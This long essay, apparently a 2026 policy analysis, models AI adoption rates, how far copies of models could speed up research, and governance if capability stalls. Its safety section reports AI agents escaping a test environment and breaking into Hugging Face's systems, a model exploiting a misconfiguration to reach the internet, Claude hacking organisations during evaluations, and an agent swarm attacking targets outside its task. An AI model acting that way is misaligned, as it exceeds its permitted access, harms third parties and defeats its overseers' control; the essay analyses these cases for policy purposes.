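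The Census figure for the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. The odds that a firm uses AI therefore rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, or about 46% a year. At 80% adoption, the odds would be 4, which is 14 times the July level. If the odds keep growing by 46% a year, they will reach 4 in about seven years, in mid-2033.

The date is less certain than it looks. With the unrounded 17.3% for November and the newer 24.6% for October, the odds grow by about 66% a year and use reaches 80% in late 2031. Individual surveys are also noisy, and the Census figure fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026. If the October figure had been one point lower, use would reach 80% in mid-2032.

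Firms' plans are a fair guide to near-term adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption had reached that level by the end of June. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 20% to 23% expected to use AI within six months, and that slightly more than that were using it by October. Longer-term forecasts differ widely. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects about 45% of firms in its member countries to use AI by 2030, up from 20% in 2025. The two American curves give 60% and 73% at the end of 2030.

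Even the faster curve may be too slow. Software companies are adding AI to products that firms already own, so a firm can start using it without deciding to. Once a few firms in a trade use AI to cut prices, their competitors will have to respond. But the curve could also be too high, because it assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. Restaurants and builders have much less use for it than software companies, and if only 70% of firms ever adopt it, the share will never reach 80%.

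The curve measures first use, so a restaurant that asked a chatbot to describe one dish counts as much as an insurer that rebuilt its claims department. Many factories installed electric motors long before they reorganised, and a firm that tells the Census it uses AI may be just as far from reorganising.

### Slow institutions or missing abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads only as fast as people and institutions change. In his keynote, Narayanan divided the process into four stages: models improve, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations adapt. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software. For example, if agents could write large and reliable programs, many firms might stop buying software and have it made for each team, which would change whom they hire.

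Patel thinks firms hold back because the models lack abilities that workers have, above all the ability to learn on the job. Either explanation could produce wide but shallow use, so the adoption figures alone aren't enough to choose between them.

New firms would be a good test of whether old habits or the models' limits are the main obstacle, because they have no old processes to protect. Suppose an accounting firm founded last year served each client with a third of the staff used by a firm founded in 1990 with similar clients. Old habits would then be the main obstacle at the older firm. If the new firm needed just as many accountants, the main obstacle would be the models' limits. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, and many of Ramp's biggest spenders are start-ups backed by venture capital. But many start-ups write software, which is what models do best, and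 neither source compares the staff that old and new firms need for the same work.

Bick and colleagues found that measures of AI exposure explain only about half of the variation in AI use between workers, and that some people use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work. Employers' rules, training and personal habits can explain that difference, which the models' abilities can't easily explain.

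Rinehart describes an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, in which those who used an AI tool spent 31% less time on email but no less time in meetings. People can speed up their own email without anyone else's agreement, but shortening a meeting takes the cooperation of everyone in it. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, although the tool may simply have been better at helping with email than with meetings.

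If missing abilities were the main obstacle to wider use of AI, use should jump when models improve. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* tested this across 19 types of department, such as engineering and marketing. Departments tended to shift more of their requests to OpenAI's strongest models if GPT-5.6 had improved more at their tasks, but the correlation was weak (0.34). With only 19 types of department, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time.

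The best evidence for Patel's view comes from organisations that are eager to use AI, because slow institutions can't explain a failure to automate work there. Epoch AI knows its own work and has repeatedly tried to automate it, but no model has met the standard it expects of its staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to be right about why the typical firm lags so far behind the heaviest users, even though both can buy the same models. But Patel's explanation fits the heaviest users better, since many of them would hand over more work if the models could do it.

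### What a halt would do to adoption

When models improve every few months, a company can make more money by waiting to adopt one. Suppose an insurer could redesign its claims process around today's model for $100,000 and save $60,000 a year. Over five years, it would make a profit of $200,000. But if it expects next year's model to halve the cost of the redesign and raise the savings to $90,000 a year, it could wait a year and still get four years of the higher savings, for a profit of $310,000. A year later, it might have the same reason to wait again.

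If models stopped improving, the insurer would gain nothing by waiting and would lose a year of savings, which would reduce its profit to $140,000. A halt could therefore speed up reorganisation even though it slowed the growth of AI's abilities.

This effect would be smaller if most of the work carried over to the next model, as tidy data, good tests and trained staff usually would. If the insurer could redesign its process now and switch to the better model next year for $5,000, it would earn $315,000 and have no reason to wait.

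Businesses might not use a slowdown in AI development to catch up with the AI they already have. An opinion article in The National welcomes a slowdown for that purpose, arguing that businesses have barely begun to use AI. But a firm that hasn't reorganised because it has little competition, or because nobody there knows how, won't start just because OpenAI has stopped releasing models. New releases also seem to encourage use, and some recent growth might not have happened without them. Between April and November 2026, while OpenAI released three new families of models, weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for its strongest models and 1.4-fold overall.

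How fast AI spreads would also depend on what caused the halt. A chip shortage would make AI more expensive just as firms were deciding whether to rely on it, and a collapse in investment would make them wonder whether their supplier would survive. Anthropic's recent two-month delay is weak evidence of how firms would react to a halt, because its customers knew that a better model was still coming.

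A long halt would also help settle the dispute between Patel and his opponents. If firms kept giving the same models more of their work for ten or twenty years, slow institutions would have been the main obstacle. If use levelled off after two or three years, even at new firms, while people still did most office work, the models' limits would have been the main obstacle.

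## Whether many copies could transform research

Slow adoption is less of an obstacle in research than in the wider economy, especially in AI research, because the companies that do most of it already use their own models heavily. Research also needs far fewer workers. In 2025, OpenAI's chips could have matched roughly 7 million people on tasks that GPT-5 could do, which is only 0.7% of the world's knowledge workers. But if we assume for illustration that the world has ten million researchers, adding 7 million would enlarge the research workforce by 70%. All the world's chips might match about 100 million people, and adding that many would make the research workforce eleven times as large.

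The workforce in a single field could grow much more. If an AI company with 3,000 researchers set aside enough chips to match the work of another 3 million, its research workforce would grow a thousandfold. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) predicted that the leading company would run 300,000 to 600,000 AI researchers in 2027 on just 6% of its chips, but he assumed much stronger models than today's. He also forecast that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million.

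These numbers shrink quickly if research takes more tokens than ordinary work. If work at the frontier of a field takes as many tokens as the highest guess, OpenAI's chips could have done the work of only 240 people.

### What extra researchers add

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the pace of progress to the number of researchers and to how much they have already discovered. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

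rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, so the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. The duplication exponent, λ, is at most 1. If λ is below 1, people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress.

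If λ is 0.4, ten times as many researchers provide only 2.5 times as much effective effort (10^0.4). The table shows how much the result depends on λ, using illustrative values because nobody has measured λ for copies of a model.

| λ | Effective effort from ten times the researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 27 times |
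| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 316 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 100,000 times |

With an exponent of 0.4, making the world's research workforce eleven times as large would make research only 2.6 times as fast, even if AI could do every part of a researcher's job. The AI company with a thousand times as many researchers would work about 16 times as fast, which passes the tenfold threshold.

That speed would not last if the number of copies stayed the same. Suppose algorithms had been getting three times as efficient every year while research effort also tripled, so that β equals λ in the formula. The company would start at 16 times its old pace, but would be back to its old pace by the time its algorithms were a thousand times as efficient. That thousandfold improvement would take about two years instead of more than six, which is a large gain but an average speed-up of only about threefold.

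The formula also implies that research can reach any speed with enough researchers. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first. Trammell therefore proposes that effective research effort is either the number of available researchers or the number that current tools can usefully coordinate, whichever is smaller.

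Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results, so Trammell expects a large one-time rise in how many researchers can work together. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Fine-tuning could make copies think less alike, though this isn't possible if their weights are fixed.

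METR has tested how much AI agents achieve with extra spending on one small research problem, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may keep making progress for longer. Still, the results fit the idea that agents soon find the easy improvements, after which more searching adds little.

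A company can also use its chips to run fewer copies faster. In Dean's calculation, a thousand specialised chips of 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second arrangement produces 7% as many tokens in total, but each copy reasons 30 times as fast. This helps when thinking causes the delay, but not when the copy is waiting for an experiment.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

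Experiments in AI research involve training models, which uses chips that could otherwise run copies. Dean expected the leading company to use 35% of its computation for experiments by the end of 2027, nearly six times as much as for running AI researchers. He thought running more AI researchers would leave the company with plenty of labour but too few experiments.

More labour might make up for fewer experiments if researchers chose them more carefully or learned more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies responded by using much more computation per employee, that would suggest labour and computation can easily replace each other.

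They did respond in this way, and the simpler version of the analysis gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Anything above 1 means extra researchers can keep speeding up progress when computation is fixed. The other version assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than computation got cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

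The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year. The 2.58 estimate also depends on how the price of computation is calculated, and a different method reduces it to 0.89.

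Even if the pessimistic version is right, a halt to frontier scaling would ease this bottleneck. The largest models would stop growing, so the compute needed for each experiment near their size would stop rising. If a company's research chips then tripled, it could run three times as many of these experiments. This applies only if the halt leaves chips for experiments and people are allowed to run those experiments.

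Between those two extremes, copies could speed up research a great deal before a lack of experiments stopped further gains. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83. At that value, with computation fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress in AI software only about 30-fold, which is three times the tenfold threshold. But if labour and computation count equally in the formula, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers the limit to twofold.

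### How much AI research copies already do

The best data come from AI companies. OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. By mid-October, they worked 5.7. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents also did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since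 OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had more chips, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from AI.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that the company divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time it took. Anthropic published only the overall shares, and its own models rated the work, so outsiders can't check how it judged particular tasks. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. METR later measured a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, just short of double.

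Why would so much AI work produce so modest a speed-up? Tadepalli's model suggests one reason. He objects that the standard formula treats any large enough group of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, AI can do only a share α of research tasks, and people have to do the rest. However many copies there are, total research effort is then at most

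(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could do alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This is the same formula as for an economy in which all the displaced workers move to the remaining jobs. The table uses Tadepalli's main value of 0.61 for σ, and its last column also assumes that λ is 0.4.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Most that research effort can grow | Most that progress can speed up |
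|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 35 times | 4.1 times |
| 90% | 370 times | 11 times |

On these assumptions, AI would have to do nearly 90% of the tasks before any number of copies could speed up research tenfold. Using Anthropic's 26% in the first row as the share of tasks AI can do is generous in one way, since people still supervise the work. But METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.4 in that row. This may be because copies duplicate less work than an exponent of 0.4 implies, or because AI adds a lot to tasks that people still lead. The models also improved between August and October.

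Independent tests of whole research projects are less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but the result fits OpenAI's finding that agents do much of the building and little of the planning.

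AI's judgement may also be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. It also reports that models often beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complex debugging. Progress on optimisation could add up to substantial savings in computation without producing the new methods Patel thinks AI needs.

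### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics avoids most of these bottlenecks. Copies can work on thousands of separate problems without waiting for one another, and Lean can check a finished proof without a mathematician reading every line. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and the collection included solutions to several of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark.

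A Lean proof establishes that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that it is the statement mathematicians care about. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so people still have to check them. The model also isn't part of "today's AI", because customers can't use it. Even so, the release is strong evidence that many copies of one model could greatly increase the number of theorems proved each year. It is weaker evidence of a tenfold speed-up in mathematics as a whole, since people would still have to choose most of the questions and understand the answers.

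Laboratory science is much harder to speed up. Suppose a biologist needs 12 rounds of experiments to find a compound that kills a particular bacterium. In each round she spends two weeks planning and analysing, and the cultures and tests take ten weeks, so the project takes 144 weeks. If AI does the planning and analysis instantly, the project still takes 120 weeks, which makes the research only 1.2 times as fast.

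Copies would help more if they chose better experiments. If they halved the number of rounds, the project would take 60 weeks, a 2.4-fold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up would require finding the compound in a single round, which would mean predicting most of the results without testing them. More copies would not make the bacteria grow faster. The laboratory could test more compounds in each round, but that would require more incubators, robots and technicians.

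AI research falls between the two. Its experiments run on chips, so companies can automate them completely and run many at once. But a training run is partly a sequence of computations that each depend on the last, and Trammell points out that faster chips shorten such a sequence but more chips don't. Some ideas are also easier to test than others. An agent can tell within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may need a large training run to learn whether a new model design is better.

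*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore describes it as plausible that AI will speed up progress on well-defined tasks, including mathematics and much of programming, without speeding up other work to a similar degree. Copies could then transform a few fields while medicine and materials science advanced only somewhat faster.

### Why capability would not stay still

AI research differs from research in fields such as biology because speeding it up with copies produces better AI, which can do more of the next round of research. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when nobody adds chips or people.

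*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the loop of AI improving AI research would have to be to sustain itself. Doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points to AI's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so each further doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research effort. For progress to keep its pace, a 4.5-point gain therefore has to roughly double research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

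The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Since staff probably overestimated the gain, the paper concluded in September that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

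This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The paper lists estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop would already pass it. At 1.5 times, the threshold rises above 40%. In the newest reports, Anthropic's staff estimate their gain at about twelvefold with a stronger internal model. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would exceed 15% per point if the new model scored fewer than about seven points more than the old one. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and if the staff have done so, the calculation means little.

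In late October, Tadepalli modeled whether progress would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued. In his model, that requires two kinds of improvement. AI has to take over more research tasks, because otherwise people become the bottleneck. It also has to do more work per chip, because otherwise the same chips are spread over more and more tasks. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as a 49% chance.

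The largest source of uncertainty is how quickly AI gets more work out of each chip. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest improvement, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli's other condition looks easier to meet, but he infers it from METR's time horizons, and real research is messier than METR's tasks. He also assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The model leaves out shortages of computation for experiments and training, so it probably makes acceleration look easier than it is.

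Even if the loop never became self-sustaining, capability would keep rising after a halt to frontier scaling. Before AI contributed much to research, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year, while training computation grew fivefold each year. If training computation stopped growing and copies made algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's figure for Anthropic, overall progress would continue at between 57% and 100% of its previous pace. This is only an illustration, since METR measured benchmark scores rather than algorithmic efficiency, and some algorithms may stop helping unless training runs grow.

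Even at a fixed training scale, then, copies of today's AI can't transform AI research while capability stays where it is, unless something stops developers from training models with the new algorithms the copies develop. If the copies are good at AI research, they help design stronger models, and any transformation that follows comes partly from those models. Capability stays closer to its present level if the copies are bad at AI research, but then the case for them transforming it fails.

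A fixed base model has a weaker version of the same problem. Copies could invent better ways to fine-tune existing models or run reinforcement learning on them, and each discovery would let developers get more from the same amount of computation. A cap of a hundredth of the original training computation per year would slow the resulting gains in capability but not prevent them.

The question as originally posed requires the models' weights to stay fixed. Copies could still do AI research and make the software that runs them more efficient, so the same chips could run more copies. But the share of research tasks that a copy could do would rise only as far as better tools and notes allowed, and the ceilings in Tadepalli's model would apply. Fields in which models can already do nearly all the work, such as proving theorems that people have stated, could speed up enormously. In most other fields,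 research could go only a few times faster, because the speed of the people doing the remaining tasks would soon limit progress.

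## Safety and governance if capability stalls while deployment grows

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training for several weeks while customers went on using their existing models. These slowdowns were too short to show how the economy would respond to a long stall, but they do show that when developers slow down, they stop training rather than deployment. Both companies also proposed rules for slowing the whole industry, and most of those rules concern future models. If capability stalled while the number of copies kept growing, however, the danger would come mainly from models already in use.

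### The restraint of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for caution. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

In September, an internal OpenAI model exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training. ChatGPT stayed available, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks later.

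Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Amodei's essay of 30 November (excerpted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company had decided that its next models needed better security and better alignment, meaning that they should behave as people intend. It says that no incident prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, was moving over 100 more, and had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. The delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

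UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter post, points out that Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

The same post argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one model and moved on to the next phase as usual. Some delay probably happened, since Anthropic had already told investors about one in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But outsiders can't tell how much it slowed the company down.

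### The proposals of 30 November

In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI's role in improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. To slow the pace, the law could cap the computation developers use to make models more capable, or it could block models that reach a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. According to UA.News, he prefers the second option. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

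Later that day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

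OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

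Perplexity also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company runs or what tools they use, both of which matter as deployment grows. A better harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights. A ceiling on perplexity would therefore not limit the number of copies, and would only loosely limit what they could do.

### Risks that ease and risks that grow

A stall would reduce the risk that a new model has unexpected dangerous abilities. Safety tests would also stay useful for longer, because stronger models would not soon replace the ones evaluators had studied. Some surprises would remain, since better scaffolds can bring out new abilities without further training. Better algorithms could also produce surprises, even if training runs stopped growing.

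Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate for superintelligence. But he thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from their economic and social effects. Even if he is right, a problem that is rare in each copy can occur often across millions of copies.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI workers cause one serious incident per million worker-days, such as deleting a hospital's appointment records. A firm with ten AI workers would average one incident every 270 years or so, so it would have little reason to worry. But 7 million AI workers, Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025, would cause seven incidents a day, or about 2,600 a year. 100 million workers would cause 100 a day, unless each worker became safer.

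Testing before release would probably miss a problem this rare. A developer that tested a model for 10,000 worker-days would have only a 1% chance of seeing even one incident, while the 7 million workers would produce one every few hours. Developers may also overlook incidents that occur in testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. We can't use those numbers to estimate how often ordinary work goes wrong, because the hacks happened in tests of hacking ability.

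The average would be misleading if many copies failed at once. Copies share mistakes, so a change in a tax form could cause every AI bookkeeper to make the same error in the same week. An average of seven incidents a day might then mean 2,600 on one day and none for the rest of the year. Hospitals, courts or banks that could handle seven incidents a day might not be able to handle 2,600 at once.

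Agents can also influence one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. A lone agent can't sacrifice itself for a group, so the attack is evidence that the number of agents matters as well as the ability of each one. A single incident isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

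Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that AI keeps improving quickly. A stall would make such an attack less likely, but swarms could still get larger.

Preventing misuse would get harder as open-weight models, which anyone can download, caught up with the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months, and Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leading companies stopped improving their models and their followers didn't, abilities that Anthropic now offers only to verified organisations might be available to everyone within about a year, though the hardest tasks could take longer. A company can add a safeguard to its closed model for all customers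 at once, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Job losses could also continue through a stall, because firms use AI for much less work than it could do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and long-term income support if the demand for labour falls permanently. In a stall, insurance and incentives would probably matter more than long-term support, because people would still have to do most of the work. Governments could plan retraining more easily if the list of tasks AI can do stopped growing.

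Concentrated power may be the risk that depends least on stronger models. Amodei warns that governments could use AI to infer intimate details about every citizen from widely available information. Current models can already read and summarise messages, so the main limits are access to the messages and the cost of reading them. If 50 million people each wrote 2,000 tokens a day, a model that costs $0.06 per million input tokens, the lowest list price in the October 2026 comparison of agents, could read all of it for $6,000 a day. Using GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $800,000 a day, not counting output.

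Amodei also fears that autonomous weapons would follow unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. That risk, too, grows with the number of weapons, even if their software never improves.

### Which rules lose force and which gain

Many current rules apply to a model based on how much computation was used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶. Amodei also proposes mandatory testing for models above a computation threshold. If weights stayed fixed, no new models would cross these thresholds, though any duties that already applied to existing models would remain.

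If training runs stopped growing, compute thresholds would still cover the largest new models, but they would miss more and more of the capable ones. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. After a little over two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations using fewer than 10²⁶, below California's threshold.

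| Rule | With fixed weights | Under fixed training scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for new models above a computation threshold | Nothing new to test | Catch the largest runs but miss efficient smaller ones |
| A wait before a new model can help build the next | Never applies | Applies to each much stronger model |
| A ceiling on perplexity | Has no effect on existing models below it | Limits what better algorithms can add |
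| Liability, monitoring and incident reporting | Cover the growing number of copies | Cover copies of both old and new models |
| Controls on inference chips | Limit the number of copies | Limit copies and experiments |

Ord anticipated part of this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He argued that if developers put their extra computation into running models instead of pretraining them, rules based on training computation could stop working. Stolen or openly released weights would also be worth less, because getting the best results from them would take a lot of chips. The first human-level systems would have less impact if each copy were very expensive to run.

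But Ord's conclusions depend on whether customers use the extra inference or developers use it in training. Developers could, for example, have a model think for a long time about many problems and then train a new model on the results. Ord thought this might revive the growth of pretraining or let AI improve itself in repeated rounds. Developers can't use inference this way if the weights stay fixed, so only his conclusions about use by customers apply here.

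Controls on inference chips would limit how many copies a country or a large company could run. Amodei wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports to China. Chip controls would limit small groups much less. At the conversion rates used earlier for the world's chips, 1,000 H100s could match the work of roughly 6,000 to 15,000 people, yet they make up only 0.005% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. Cloud companies could check who rents that many chips, but a hospital group and a gang of fraudsters might rent the same number, so the checks would also have to cover what customers do with them.

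Rules on how AI is used still work when a user switches to an open-weight model, because they apply whichever model makes the decision. A government could, for example, require a person to approve any payment above a certain size, or forbid AI from denying someone medical treatment. Such rules need enough qualified people to carry out the checks.

Liability would also become more effective the longer the same models stayed in use. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed AI regulations. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. A company that releases a new model every few months can plausibly say it didn't know about a fault, but that is much less plausible if thousands of customers have reported the same fault in the same model for two years.

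Proving fault requires records, so liability works best alongside monitoring and incident reporting. Reports are especially valuable when many users run identical copies of a model, because a fault one hospital finds probably affects every other hospital that uses the model the same way. Amodei would require prompt reports of serious incidents in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. The deletion of appointment records might not fall under any of these. If deployment is the main source of risk, the reporting rules should also cover ordinary accidents above some level of harm.

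### Preparing for failures

Rules will not prevent every incident, so society also has to be able to withstand and recover from those that happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations is hard to enforce and makes everyone depend on those organisations, whose failure could be disastrous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that development may have to slow to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

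A stall would make defending software easier because the threat would change more slowly. Suppose a hospital uses the strongest available model to search its software for security flaws, finds 200, and takes six months to fix them. If attackers get a much better model in the meantime, the hospital has to start again, but if they are still using the same model, they will find far fewer flaws than before. Some flaws will remain, and attackers may find them by running more copies of the model for longer than the hospital did.

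The hospital could also keep offline backups, arrange to switch to another company's model, and keep enough staff who know how to book appointments without AI. These precautions cost money every year and bring no benefit in most years, so competing firms may leave them out unless regulators or insurers insist. They also help only with repairable damage, such as lost appointment records, and not with irreversible harm such as the release of a dangerous virus.

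### Whether a halt stores up a dangerous jump

Critics of pauses object that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a halt, so developers could use several years of improvements at once when it ended. Suppose nobody trains a new large model for three years, but experiments on small models make training algorithms three times as efficient each year. Suppose also the number of chips available for a single run doubles each year, because companies keep buying chips to run more copies and could switch them to training.

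After three years, the algorithms would be 27 times as efficient and a developer could use 8 times as many chips, which together is equivalent to a training run 216 times as large. If training computation had kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms had kept improving threefold, that progress would have been spread over about two years, but society would instead face it in a single step.

If only training scale were fixed, developers would use better algorithms as soon as they had them. The later jump would then come only from the eightfold increase in chips, which is worth about nine months of progress at the old pace. In either case, every chip a company bought during the halt to run copies would make the later jump larger.

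The usual reply is that a halt gives researchers more time for safety work. Amodei, who wants a slowdown rather than a halt, thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He considers today's models excellent for studying these problems. He believes that if a slowdown delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two, and researchers used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

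This reply is strongest if lessons from today's models also apply to the ones that come after the halt. That becomes less likely as the jump gets larger, since a method that keeps a current model honest may fail with a much stronger one. Regulators could reduce the problem by ending the halt gradually, for example by letting developers use the 216-fold increase in five steps of about threefold each, with safety tests after every step. Amodei's capability thresholds and OpenAI's ceiling would be more useful during this gradual release than during the stall.

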